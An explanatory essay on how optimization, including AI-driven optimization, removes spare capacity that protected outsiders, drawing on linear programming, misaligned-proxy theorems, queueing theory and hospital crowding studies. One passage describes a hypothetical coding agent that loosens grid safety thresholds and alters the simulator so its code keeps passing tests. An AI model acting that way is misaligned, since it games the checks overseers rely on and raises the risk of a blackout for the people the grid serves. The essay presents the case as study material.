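# Protective slack: how optimization can remove buffers that shielded people outside its objective

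## What protective slack is and whom it protects

Suppose a delivery firm keeps twelve vans at a depot beside a river but needs only ten on an ordinary day. In past floods, drivers used the two spare vans to carry medicine to villages the water had cut off. The firm then buys a scheduling program that shows two vans sitting idle nearly every day, so the firm sells them.

The depot is invented, but the terms that describe it apply widely. *Slack* is capacity, stock, time or friction beyond what a system needs to meet its stated objective under expected conditions. *Protective slack* is slack whose removal would make some third party worse off, whether or not anyone intended the protection. The spare vans were slack because the firm could do a normal day's work without them, and protective because the villages are worse off now that the vans are gone.

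An *optimizer* is any process, human, software or AI, that searches for the choices that score best on a given objective. The *objective* is the quantity someone has set it to raise or lower, such as cost, travel time or profit. A *constraint* is a limit the optimizer must respect, whatever the effect on the objective. In the notation of *Rethinking Optimization* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2025), the optimizer picks, from a set X of permitted solutions, the x that gives the best value of f(x). For the depot, x is a number of vans and a set of routes, f(x) is the yearly cost, and one constraint might be that every parcel arrives the same day. The villagers are *third parties*, people whom a system affects but whose interests appear in neither its objective nor its constraints.

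An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who took no part in the decision causing it. The medicine runs were a positive externality, a benefit to outsiders. Selling the vans differs from pouring waste into the river because it ends a benefit that nobody had promised. Whether the firm owed the villages anything is a hard question, but the definition of protective slack depends only on whether the villagers end up worse off.

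Plenty of slack fails that test. A spare van with a broken engine protects nobody, and neither does a thirteenth working van if two can carry all the medicine.

### Three ways slack protects

Spare capacity or time can absorb a surge. The vans did this, and so does an empty hospital bed or a few unscheduled minutes between two trains. The benefit comes rarely and all at once. If the river floods on three days a year, the spare vans protect people less than one percent of the time, and the benefit will barely show in a yearly average.

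Surplus can also benefit people who did not pay for it. A bakery that bakes too much may give away what it doesn't sell. In this case the benefit is steady, and the recipients may come to plan around it. It often shows up in the recipient's books, which the bakery's accountant has no reason to check.

Friction protects by making a harmful act slow or expensive. An awkward junction at the end of a residential street slows every driver who uses it, so most through traffic stays on the main road. Many frictions are unplanned, but some are deliberate, such as the waiting periods that legislators and market operators write into their rules. Friction is the hardest of these protections to see because the journeys and frauds it deters never happen.

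### Outsiders and participants

A resident beside a busy road is a third party in the full sense, with no custom or labour to withdraw from the drivers or from the company whose navigation software routes them. Workers, patients and pupils are in a different position because they deal with the system directly. Its stated purpose or the law usually gives their interests some weight, though perhaps too little.

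Nokhiz and colleagues give an office example in which the line between participants and third parties is unclear. A company wants to cut the time its staff spend waiting at the water cooler. It divides the day into slots, caps the number of people in each, assigns every employee to exactly one slot, and chooses the assignment with the least total delay. Queues shrink, but employees also have fewer of the chance conversations in which they pass on information and come to trust each other. Nokhiz and colleagues class the employees as *external* stakeholders, although they work inside the firm, because management left their goals out of the objective and gave them no direct say in it. The example is an illustration based on earlier research about informal contact at work, with no data from a real office. Still, the classification seems right, because the same person can be a participant with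 respect to wages and a third party with respect to conversation.

The proposed repair adds a term for the costs and benefits of contact between each pair of employees, but it selects which contacts to count by their contribution to productivity. Employees' satisfaction enters later, as feedback for adjusting the numbers. An objective can therefore include an interest and still give it less weight than the people who hold it would.

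The distinction matters because participants can respond to harm. Workers can quit or bargain, patients can complain, and parents can see the head teacher, so some of the damage also affects whoever ordered the change. Harm to a resident may never affect that person. Most real cases mix the two positions. An empty hospital bed serves a patient already on the ward's list, but also someone who will crash a car next month and has never dealt with the hospital. Some of the villagers across the river presumably order parcels, so they are customers as well as residents.

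### Kept on purpose, or there by accident

Some protective slack is deliberate. A fire brigade keeps a crew on standby, and a reservoir operator leaves room for storm water. Such slack tends to have a budget line, a written standard and an official whose job includes defending it. Cost-cutters may still succeed in removing it, but they will have to argue for the cut first.

The two vans had no such defender. Perhaps the firm bought them for a contract that fell through. Organizations record why they pay for things, but nobody paid for these vans to help the villages, so the asset register lists only two vehicles and their mileage. The management report gives the depot's *utilization*, the share of available capacity in use, as 83 percent. A few drivers remember the medicine runs. The villagers remember that a van came, but they don't know that it came only because the depot had one to spare.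 An analyst who read all the firm's documents would reasonably conclude that the vans do nothing, and a program that works from the same records would also have no information about the medicine runs.

People also keep some slack deliberately but off the books. In *Resilience and lean, just-in-time management*, Friedberg, a sociologist of organizations, describes the unofficial and semi-official stockpiles that build up around a factory so that a late delivery does not halt production. Friedberg credits similar hidden reserves with carrying French public hospitals through the Covid crisis, when experts had feared a collapse. With higher management and its procedures out of the way, staff found resources and energy that they could redirect on the spot. The account is an observation without figures, and postponing planned operations must also have freed beds. Still, the hospitals plausibly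 had a buffer that their staff understood and central planners would have missed.

### Earlier accounts of slack

Economists and organization theorists studied slack long before anyone worried about software removing it. They mostly asked what it did for whoever held it.

The classic treatment of *organizational slack* is Richard Cyert and James March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They saw a firm as a coalition of managers, shareholders, workers, suppliers and others, and slack as the gap between the firm's resources and the payments needed to hold the coalition together. They thought real firms maintained this gap, for instance by paying higher wages or charging lower prices than they had to, whereas conventional theory puts it at zero in equilibrium. Suzuki (2013), in *Organizational Slack, Structure, and Learning*, reviews later research and quotes their view that slack steadies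 a firm by absorbing surplus in good years, so that ambitions rise more slowly, and by serving as an emergency fund in bad years. Later researchers disagreed about whether slack encourages the firm's own innovation and risk-taking. Some found that it does, some that it discourages them, and some that it helps only up to a point.

Suzuki's review draws one distinction that matters for outsiders. *Absorbed* slack is excess inventory, machine capacity and support staff, while *unabsorbed* slack is cash and securities, which managers can use for almost anything. A firm that sells two vans and banks the money has converted absorbed slack into unabsorbed slack, and on paper it is no less secure than before. But money in the bank can't deliver insulin by evening, so the villages are less secure.

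Harvey Leibenstein saw much the same phenomenon as waste. Leibenstein (1966), in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"*, began with estimates of what economies lose when monopolies and tariffs send resources to the wrong places. Most were tiny, such as 0.07 percent of national product for American monopoly in 1929. Losses from firms' poor use of what they already had looked far larger. Advisers from the International Labour Organization had visited factories in several countries and reported cost reductions, often above 25 percent, mostly from simple changes to layout, materials handling, work methods and pay, without new capital. Leibenstein called what these factories had lacked *X-efficiency*. He conceded that the evidence was patchy, because the firms may not have been typical and some returned to their old methods after the advisers left. Leibenstein (1982), in *This Week's Citation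 Classic*, recalled reports of managers who heard about apparently costless improvements and never made them.

Leibenstein's finding implies that a great deal of slack is probably just waste, and that people are often right to look for it. He was not writing about outsiders, but the finding also suggests how slack that protects them by accident can last. A firm that minimized its costs, as textbooks assume, would sell two idle vans within a year, but in a real firm they can survive for ten years because nobody examines them.

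The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has also used "slack" to mean the spare time, money and attention that let a person wait for a better offer, plan ahead, or do the decent thing when it requires a sacrifice. Scott Alexander's *Studies On Slack*, published on Slate Star Codex, takes the term from Mowshowitz and applies it to competition. Alexander imagines animals that need three separate mutations to get an eye. Each part makes the animal need 1 percent more food and is useless without the other two, so under fierce competition an animal with only one part loses out before its descendants can acquire the rest. Eyes evolve only where competition is weaker, though with no competition at all they would never spread. Alexander finds the same pattern in academic tenure, in the tariffs that sheltered Japanese carmakers, and in the research laboratories of monopolies such as AT&T.

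Alexander argues that no competitor can safely ease off alone. Slack survives when a larger group sets rules that protect it and benefits from those rules, as a university does if tenure leads to better research. This mechanism is unreliable for protective slack. The depot gains no advantage by helping villages that pay it nothing, and a rival with ten vans can undercut it. Help would have to come from a body that represents the villagers, such as the county council, which probably doesn't know about the vans.

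### What AI changes

Managers were cutting slack well before they had AI to help. A program that gets rid of two vans is making a cut that a zealous manager could have made in 1990. According to Friedberg, managers learned to treat buffers as "organizational fat" when Japanese just-in-time methods spread through Western companies. The first cuts were easy and improved performance, since a lot of fat had built up. Later cuts removed useful slack, which many firms discovered only when supply chains broke down during Covid.

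Firms often hold a buffer against their own uncertainty, and better forecasting reduces the buffer they need. Suppose that the firm, unlike before, kept its two spare vans for days when parcels ran above the forecast. If the forecast errors follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1.2 vans, and the firm accepts running short on one day in twenty, it needs 1.64 × 1.2 spare vans, or about two. A model that halves the error halves the buffer to one. The firm's customers face the same risk as before. The villages have lost a van, but their risk has not fallen, because better parcel forecasts don't make the river flood less often.

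Software can also adjust many buffers at once, and quickly. When one manager cuts the spare vans at one depot, a nearby depot may still have one to lend, and if the cuts take years, somebody may notice the effect and object. A program that runs forty depots can remove the spares from all of them in a week, leaving every depot short of vans when a flood comes.

In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an assessment published by the German Informatics Society, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) warn that AI-driven optimization could erode the diversity and redundancy on which essential systems such as farming rely, and that dependence on a few dominant models could expose whole sectors to the same failure. They drew on a literature review and six expert interviews and did not measure any buffer before and after an AI system arrived, so their work does not show how often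 such losses occur. Given what the software can do, it is reasonable to infer that AI will remove protective slack faster than lean management did, but this has not yet been shown.

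## Why an optimizer uses up slack it was not told to keep

The delivery firm has sold two of its twelve vans. Suppose it then buys better routing software and can do an ordinary day's work with eight. Two of the remaining ten vans now sit idle, so for the moment the villages across the river can get their medicine during a flood again. The usual way of valuing spare capacity gives the tenth van a value of zero.

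### The price of an idle van

That value is a *shadow price*, the amount by which the best achievable objective would change if the firm could loosen a constraint by one unit. The constraint here is the size of the fleet. The cheapest plan uses eight vans, so adding an eleventh or losing the tenth would not change the lowest achievable cost. *Duality*, a chapter of Van Roy and Mason's course notes on linear programming (optimization in which the objective and the constraints are all weighted sums), describes a shadow price as the most a firm should pay for another unit of a resource and the least it should accept for a unit it owns. The tenth van's shadow price is zero, so by this rule the firm should accept any offer for it, and selling it appears to cost the firm nothing. The firm's cost does not include any harm to flood victims, so their need for the van cannot affect the shadow price.

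The notes give the example of a factory that makes cars and trucks. Its best plan earns $77.3 million and runs metal stamping and engine assembly at full capacity. One more percent of stamping capacity would add about $681,000 to profit, and one more percent of engine capacity about $92,000. Truck assembly runs at 43 percent of capacity, so its shadow price is zero. Multiplying each capacity by its shadow price and adding the results gives the full $77.3 million, which means this method credits all of the profit to the resources the factory is short of.

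The same pattern holds in every linear program, and mathematicians call it *complementary slackness*. At an optimum, each resource either has nothing left over or has a price of zero. In symbols, let x be the plan, bᵢ the amount of resource i available, aᵢ·x the amount the plan uses, and yᵢ the shadow price. Then, for every i,

yᵢ × (bᵢ − aᵢ·x) = 0.

For the vans, bᵢ − aᵢ·x is 10 − 8 = 2, so yᵢ must be zero. The proof starts from the fact that all the resources together, valued at their shadow prices, are worth exactly the best profit. The resources the plan uses are already worth at least that much, because at shadow prices the inputs of each product are worth at least what the product earns. The leftovers are therefore worth nothing in total, and since neither a price nor a leftover can be negative, every resource with something left over must have a price of zero.

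Van Roy and Mason warn that shadow prices hold only for small changes. The firm can lose two of its ten vans and still deliver every parcel, but if it loses a third, some parcels stay in the depot.

A price of zero doesn't by itself get rid of a van. It means only that the firm gains nothing by keeping it. To see when the van goes, let the program choose the fleet size F as well as the number of vans x that it sends out. Each van on the road costs c a year and each van the firm owns costs h, for insurance and parking. The program minimizes

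cx + hF, with x ≥ 8 and F ≥ x.

If h is one pound, the optimal fleet is F = 8, but if h is zero, fleets of eight, ten and fifty all tie. The optimizer will therefore remove a van worth thousands of pounds a year to the villages to save one pound, if the objective includes that pound but omits the van's value to the villages.

### From indifference to extreme values

AI researchers described the same problem informally before anyone proved much about it. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell considered a system that optimizes a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. He wrote that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which is a problem if people care about one of those variables.

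*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns a reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. The broken vase is a *side effect*, a change an agent makes to the world that its objective neither rewards nor penalizes. Amodei and colleagues argued that an objective covering only one aspect of a large environment implicitly places no value on the rest, so an agent may cause major disruption if that brings "even a tiny advantage" for its task. The pound a year is an advantage of this kind. A designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but there may be far too many similar side effects to list.

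They also expected side effects to do more harm than good on average, because the existing state of the world may reflect what people want. The argument is a little weaker for protection that arose by accident, since nobody chose to have medicine vans. But people adapt to what they have. A villager who knows a van always comes may keep less insulin in the fridge, and losing the van would then be worse than never having had one.

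### A model of the trade-off

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned this informal worry into a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a *principal*, the person or firm the optimizer works for, cares about L attributes of the world, s₁ to s_L, and prefers more of each, so true utility U(s) rises with every attribute. A state is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and also rises with every attribute. This is a shared resource constraint, because more of one attribute leaves less room for the others. Each attribute i has a lower bound bᵢ.

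The principal can't write down everything that matters, so they give the optimizer a proxy objective that is continuous, covers only J of the L attributes, and increases with each of those J. The optimizer then moves the world through feasible states until the proxy score is as high as possible, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call *complete optimization*.

Theorem 1 states that if the process settles at some state s\*, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lower bound there. The proof runs by contradiction:

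1. Suppose that an unmentioned attribute k is still above its lower bound at s\*.
2. Lower k slightly. Because C rises with every attribute, the new state uses less of the shared resource, so there is some to spare.
3. Spend part of what is spare on an attribute j that the proxy covers. Because C is continuous, a small enough increase in j keeps the state feasible.
4. The proxy score is now higher than at s\*, since it rises with j and doesn't depend on k at all.
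5. But complete optimization was supposed to have reached the best possible score at s\*. The supposition in step 1 is therefore false.

Steps 2 and 3 correspond to the sale of the van. Giving up something the objective doesn't mention frees a resource that the optimizer can use.

The theorem does not establish how bad the result is. If an attribute's lower bound is a tolerable level, the principal might be content with the outcome. Theorem 2 covers the severe case. Suppose that for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with true utility of at least u is *compact*, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Under this condition, for any proxy of the kind described, any unmentioned attribute k and any utility level u, however low, there is a threshold B such that if bₖ is below B,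 complete optimization brings true utility down to u or lower. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved the converse, that if the guarantee holds for every such proxy, the sets are compact.

The proof that compactness leads to the loss resembles that of Theorem 1. Compactness ensures that, among the states with utility of at least u, one has the highest proxy score. From that state, the optimizer can still lower k and raise j if k is far enough above its minimum. The resulting proxy score is higher than that of any state with utility of at least u, so an optimizer that fully maximizes the proxy must end in a state with utility below u.

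Compactness is a strong condition, but it can follow from familiar economic assumptions. It holds if the utility gained from each additional unit of resources put into an attribute falls toward zero as that attribute grows, and if two technical conditions are met: utility and resource use are both sums over separate attributes, and another unit of any attribute always uses at least some fixed positive amount of resources.

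### Four attributes and a limit of 100

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Utility is A + B + C + D, and the sum of the four squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the proxy covers only A and B.

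Equal shares give each of the four attributes 5, since 4 × 5² = 100, for a total of 20, the highest possible. With a lower bound of zero for each attribute, optimizing only A and B gives those two √50 each, or about 7.07, and leaves C and D at zero, for a total of 14.14. The states below follow one path to that result, starting where C and D are high.

| A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy score (A + B) | Total |
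|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 6.78 | 4.00 | 17.56 |
| 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 20.00 |
| 6.78 | 2.00 | 13.56 | 17.56 |
| 7.00 | 1.00 | 14.00 | 16.00 |
| 7.07 | 0.00 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Along the first part of the path, optimizing the incomplete objective raises the total from 17.56 to 20, so an early review would report a success. The harm comes later, and the last step has the worst trade-off, with the proxy gaining 0.14 while C and D together lose 2. Protective slack may well disappear in the same order, with the first cuts removing real waste and doing little harm to anyone, and the last ones harming outsiders a great deal for almost no gain.

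The damage stops at 14.14 because nothing here can fall below zero. The unlimited losses in Theorem 2 require an attribute that can fall much further.

### When the loss falls on someone else

In the original model, all four attributes matter to the principal, who ends up with 14.14 instead of 20 and so has a strong reason to intervene. If instead A and B matter to the firm, while C and D matter only to the villagers, C and D still go to zero, because the proof of Theorem 1 does not depend on who values the unmentioned attributes. Theorem 2 also holds if U is read as the welfare of everyone affected.

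The firm's own utility, however, is now A + B, which rises from 4 to 14.14 without ever falling. As the principal, the firm sees no loss and has no reason to correct the objective. One remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is for the principal to revise the objective at intervals, but this relies on the principal minding what has happened.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two kinds of alignment that fit the two cases. An AI system has *direct alignment* if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whatever it does to others, and *social alignment* if its goals take account of the welfare of everyone it affects. They imagine Ted, who builds a program to screen job applicants. Ted leaves race out of the data to avoid bias, but the program picks up the same bias from names and addresses. This is a failure of direct alignment, and Ted presumably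 wants to fix it. They also imagine Mark, who learns that a recommendation system meant to maximize engagement on his social network has sharply increased political polarization, and "does not change course". This is a failure of social alignment, because the system did its assigned job but harmed others.

Mark at least knows about the loss, whereas the depot's manager may never hear that a village went without insulin, because the villagers send the firm no reports. A manager who did hear might well keep a van out of decency, but then the firm's objective would informally include the villagers' interest. Otherwise, the villagers' loss is an externality, and the firm can become more efficient by its own measure while total welfare falls.

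### Where the argument fails

The mathematics is sound, so any weakness has to be in the assumptions, and several of them often fail in practice.

This argument does not predict that an optimizer will remove a buffer that costs nothing to keep. For example, h = 0 for two old vans that nobody would buy, standing untaxed in a yard with no other use. Keeping them and scrapping them score the same, so the result depends on how the program breaks ties. The constraint in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model excludes such cases, because every attribute uses up some of the shared resource. Most real buffers do cost something. A human manager will often ignore a tiny saving because it may not be worth the effort of finding, but that reason is much weaker for software that checks every line of the budget each night.

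An optimizer also keeps slack that serves its objective. If one of the ten vans breaks down most weeks, the firm needs a ninth van to deliver its parcels on time, and the villages happen to benefit. But they get only as much protection as the breakdowns justify. When the firm buys more reliable vans, it gets rid of the ninth van, even though the river floods as often as before.

In the example with four attributes, suppose a law requires C and D to be at least 3 each. Their squares use up 18 of the 100, which leaves 82 for A and B, or 6.40 each. The total is 18.81, much better than the 14.14 without the law. The firm's own score drops by only 1.34, while the villagers gain 6. Theorem 1 still holds, with the legal minimum as the new lower bound, so the optimizer lowers C and D to exactly 3. A minimum standard therefore tends to become the actual standard, and any protection above it disappears.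 The rule also has a shadow price. Lowering both minimums from 3 to 2 would raise the firm's score by about 0.76, which gives the firm a reason to lobby for the change.

Optimization may also stop early. In the table, an optimizer that stopped when A and B reached 5 would leave everyone together as well off as possible. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, proved a general result along these lines, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Their agent maximizes λ times the expected proxy reward, minus a penalty for straying from a baseline way of behaving that uses no knowledge of the environment or of what the designer wants. A larger λ means harder optimization. Under a mild condition, however little information about the designer's true preferences the proxy is allowed to carry, some proxy and some λ above zero do better than the baseline. The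 result shows that a good λ exists but does not give its value, and a firm whose own score is still rising has no motive to look for it.

Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that its code keeps passing. Outages fall, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. The safety margin in those thresholds was protective slack, but the reward penalized the shutdowns it caused. Marklund and colleagues note that an agent acting at random would be unlikely to do much harm, since even getting a code change accepted takes skill. They concede that a designer can rule out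 any particular failure after spotting it, but they worry that nobody can list all the failures in advance.

A modest target might seem to be another way out. An agent that has to make 15 widgets, and gains nothing from a sixteenth, has little obvious reason to push anything to extremes. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, accepts that Russell's claim is less obvious in this case and then finds a difficulty. Suppose the agent's score is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets. Its expected score is then

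−var(v) − (E(v) − 15)².

The agent can bring the second term to zero by aiming at 15. The first term is the variance of output, which the agent can keep shrinking indefinitely in an uncertain world, for instance by building excess capacity or taking control of its suppliers. Such an agent would add slack instead of removing it, but the added slack might not help the villages. A depot whose target is to deliver exactly 98 percent of parcels on time could keep four spare vans and refuse to lend any of them in a flood, because lending them would make its deliveries less predictable.

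### Agents that leave capacity idle

The argument above is about an ideal optimizer, and current AI agents can fall well short of one. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports simulations in which agents built on language models left capacity unused even when they needed it.

Each of 16 agents had to finish one job on either of two servers before a deadline. Server B could process two jobs per round. Server A was down for the first two rounds and then came back with room for six, but the status report ran two rounds late and still listed it as unavailable. One set of trials tested whether agents would find the recovered server. The program sent every unfinished agent to B for two rounds, then let the remaining 12 choose. With only the basic instructions, or with a reminder of the rules, two models never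 tried A in 1,152 combined decisions. Agents did try A when the prompt also described how it could recover, but how often depended heavily on the layout of the status report.

Another set of trials gave the agents proof that A was working. Nine agents remained, with one round to go, and each received a record of a successful request at A. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the group completes

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

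jobs, so seven at A and two at B would complete eight. Ezaki and colleagues ran 24 groups for each of five models. GPT-6 Luna completed 6.04 jobs on average. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 6.00 each. In these four, nearly every agent crowded onto A and left B idle. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite leaned toward the smaller server instead and completed 4.88. Agents choosing independently, each picking A with a probability of about 0.74, would have averaged 7.40.

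The agents could not see each other's choices, and all nine received identical prompts, so they tended to make the same choice. Giving each agent a different random number, without instructions for using it, raised Sol to 7.38 jobs and Gemini to 7.42. Luna and Haiku kept choosing A almost every time.

So a group of agents may not use everything within reach, even with a goal and accurate information. This is a fairly weak reason to doubt that AI will remove every buffer as thoroughly as Theorem 1 implies. Each agent was told to finish only its own job, and nobody gave the group an objective, so the experiment did not test how a single optimizer treats a pool of slack. The waste came from crowding, and no agent held back for anyone else's sake. The idle places on server B protected nobody, and leaving them unused made jobs miss their deadline.

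This idleness may not last either. Ezaki and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, a coordinating AI with access to all pending jobs that could assign each one to a server with room. If it worked, it would fill the two empty places on server B, and anyone outside the group who relied on those places would lose them.

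## Spare capacity that absorbs surges: queues and hospital beds

The delivery firm's program was based on an ordinary day. That works for parcels, which can wait in the depot overnight, but less well for patients. A doctor who needs 20 minutes per patient can see three an hour. If an average of 2.4 patients arrive each hour, a planner who works from averages will find a fifth of the doctor's time left over and give it a shadow price of zero. But in some hours five patients arrive, and the doctor can catch up only by using that spare time.

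### How waiting grows

In 1961 the mathematician John Kingman published an approximation for the average wait in a queue with one server:

W ≈ [ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [(cₐ² + cₛ²) / 2] × τ

W is the average time a person waits before service starts, τ is the average service time, and ρ is utilization, written as a fraction. The symbols cₐ and cₛ measure how irregular arrivals and service times are. The first is the standard deviation of the gaps between arrivals divided by the average gap, and the second is the same ratio for service times. If patients arrived at equal intervals and each took exactly 20 minutes, both would be zero, and nobody would wait at any utilization below 100 percent.

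In the simplest random queue, people arrive independently of one another and service times follow an exponential distribution, with many short visits and a few very long ones. In this case, cₐ and cₛ both equal 1, the approximation is exact, and the average wait is ρ/(1 − ρ) times the average service time.

| Utilization | Doctor's idle minutes per hour | Average wait, in service times | Average wait at 20 minutes per patient |
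|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12 | 4 | 1 h 20 min |
| 85% | 9 | 5.7 | 1 h 53 min |
| 90% | 6 | 9 | 3 h |
| 95% | 3 | 19 | 6 h 20 min |

From each row to the next, three more idle minutes per hour become work, so the manager's saving grows evenly. But the average wait grows by 33 minutes at the first step, 67 at the second and 200 at the third. These are long-run averages for a queue that never closes, so a surgery that shuts at six would not reach them, but waits accelerate in the same way in any queue with random arrivals.

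Waits grow faster as utilization rises because a backlog is cleared in time that would otherwise be idle. If ten people are waiting and the doctor is at 80 percent utilization, the doctor finishes one patient every 20 minutes while an average of 0.8 new ones arrive, so the queue takes about 17 hours to clear. At 95 percent it takes about 67 hours, and another rush will probably come before then.

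Keeping the doctor busy 95 percent of the time instead of 90 saves the clinic three minutes of the doctor's time in each hour, but adds about 600 minutes to the total wait of the patients who arrive in that hour.

### Deaths on crowded wards

A hospital department has many beds, so it can run fuller than a single doctor before queues form. But it can't make a stroke patient wait, so it has to absorb surges in other ways. Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes (2013), in *Stress on the Ward*, list the buffers it uses. Planners usually aim for average occupancy of 85 to 90 percent, which leaves some beds empty. Managers bring in temporary staff and cancel planned operations at short notice. Doctors and nurses work harder and stay later. Kuntz and colleagues expected patients to be fairly safe while these buffers lasted, and expected staff to cut corners and make more mistakes under stress once they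 ran out.

They tested this on the records of 82,280 patients in 256 departments of 83 German hospitals in 2004 and 2005. Every patient had one of six dangerous conditions, such as a heart attack, a stroke or pneumonia. For each of a patient's first seven full days, they related the risk of death to the highest midnight occupancy the patient had experienced so far, adjusting for age, other illnesses, department, season and weekday. Their model allowed the effect of occupancy to change at one point and estimated that point.

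The estimated tipping point was 92.5 percent occupancy, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 88.9 to 96.0. The risk of death rose steeply above that level, while occupancy had no detectable effect below it. About 17 percent of the patients were exposed to occupancy above the tipping point, and 541 of them died. Kuntz and colleagues attribute 78 of those deaths to the crowding, which is about one in seven of the deaths in that group and about one in 55 of all 4,247 deaths in the sample.

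The figure of 78 deaths is a model's prediction of how many fewer people would have died if occupancy had stopped at 92.5 percent. Another possible explanation is that doctors send healthier patients home when beds run short, which leaves a sicker group behind. A second model that allowed for this put the tipping point at 92.4 percent, so early discharge probably does not explain the result. The lack of daily staffing figures is a bigger problem, because the researchers could not tell a shortage of beds from a shortage of nurses.

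The researchers also didn't know how many beds each department actually had in use, so they counted its fullest night as 100 percent. This matters to anyone considering 92.5 percent as a target. If a department with 60 official beds never had more than 54 patients, its tipping point would be 50 patients, or 83 percent of its official beds.

A Swiss study casts doubt on any single threshold. *The effect of time-varying capacity utilization on 14-day in-hospital mortality* (Sharma, Moffa and colleagues, 2022) analysed 1,152,506 inpatient cases in 102 general hospitals over one year. It counted a day as busy if it fell in the top 15 percent for that hospital. The cutoff averaged 83.1 percent of the hospital's own peak but ranged from 42.1 to 95.9 percent, with the lowest values in small hospitals. Each additional busy day raised a patient's odds of dying within 14 days by 2 percent (confidence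 interval 1 to 3 percent). Since 1.5 percent of patients died in that period, this is about three more deaths per 10,000 patients for each busy day.

Crowding today changes how many patients leave tomorrow, and ordinary regression handles this feedback badly. Sharma and colleagues therefore reweighted the records so that patient turnover and case complexity no longer predicted who would be exposed to busy days. Their estimate is causal only if they left out no important variables, and they too had no staffing data. They also measured crowding for whole hospitals, which can hide one overfull ward among several quiet ones. The limit may be even lower in intensive care. *Survival among people hospitalized with COVID-19 in Switzerland* found that survival began to worsen once national intensive-care occupancy reached about 70 percent.

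Boden, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Lowering levels of bed occupancy is associated with decreased inhospital mortality*, followed the Royal Derby Hospital in England for 32 months, before and after managers took a range of steps that cut average occupancy of medical beds from 93.7 to 90.2 percent. Three measures of mortality fell by 4.5 to 4.8 percent on average. The study is useful because the hospital lowered occupancy deliberately, but it covers only one hospital, and the steps that freed beds may have improved care in other ways.

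Together, the studies make it likely that very high occupancy kills some patients, though the size of the effect and the level at which it starts remain uncertain. A hospital could easily miss the effect, since departments in the German data were above the tipping point on only 4 percent of days. Scholtes warned in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Researchers identify the safety 'tipping point' at which hospitals fail* (2014) that occasional breaches may not show up in a hospital's aggregate statistics, so the hospital can appear safe when it isn't.

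### The same safety with fewer idle beds

Not every hospital needs more empty beds, because sharing existing capacity can also shorten waits. Two doctors with separate queues, each busy 90 percent of the time, keep patients waiting nine service times on average. If they share one queue, the average wait falls to ρ²/(1 − ρ²) service times, or about 4.3, because neither doctor sits idle while patients wait for the other. The clinic could instead use this gain to save money by cutting idle time roughly in half, but at the resulting 94.9 percent utilization, the average wait would return to nine service times.

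Kuntz and colleagues estimated the effect of sharing beds by grouping the 83 hospitals into 43 clusters of neighbours and recalculating occupancy as if departments of the same type within each cluster pooled their beds. The number of patients exposed to occupancy above the tipping point fell from 14,321 to 10,114, and the model predicted 27 fewer deaths, about a third of the 78. The calculation used actual daily patient counts, so it accounts for days in those two years when neighbouring hospitals filled up together. It leaves out the cost and risk of moving patients, and competing hospitals may refuse to cooperate.

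Hospitals could also staff extra beds only on crowded days. Kuntz and colleagues estimate that 1 percent more capacity, fully staffed all year, would cost €30.4 million and save about 22 lives a year. Installing the same beds but staffing them only on days above the tipping point would cost €17.4 million and, in the model, save as many lives. Full staffing would take another 52 doctors and 164 nurses, and the cheaper plan assumes that hospitals can find them on crowded days and pay them nothing on the rest. If those people have to be on call, they give up free time to provide some of the slack that the hospital would otherwise pay for.

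AI bed management could help in a similar way. A program that predicts discharges and schedules planned admissions to match would make patient flow more regular, which lowers the middle term in Kingman's formula. Halving that term at 90 percent utilization cuts the average wait from 9 service times to 4.5. A manager could instead raise utilization to 94.7 percent and keep the average wait at 9. Patients would notice no difference until demand exceeded the forecast. If arrivals then stayed 3 percent higher, the average wait would rise to about 20 service times, compared with about 13 in the old, irregular system at 90 percent.

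### People waiting for an ambulance

A hospital's objective partly covers the patients it admits. English hospitals publish death rates and have a four-hour target for dealing with emergency patients. Those figures leave out someone at home with chest pain who is waiting for an ambulance stuck outside a full hospital.

When the wards are full, patients whom doctors have decided to admit stay in the emergency department, which staff call *boarding*. They occupy cubicles that new arrivals need, so ambulance crews have to keep looking after the patients they have brought and can't answer the next call. Yoon, Boyle and colleagues (2026) studied 25 Queensland hospitals in *The Association Between Access Block And Ambulance Ramping*. Patients who spent more than eight hours in the emergency department before getting a ward bed had also waited longer to leave the ambulance stretcher, an average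 of 49 minutes in 2022 compared with 37 for other patients. Ambulances also responded more slowly to new calls when handovers took longer.

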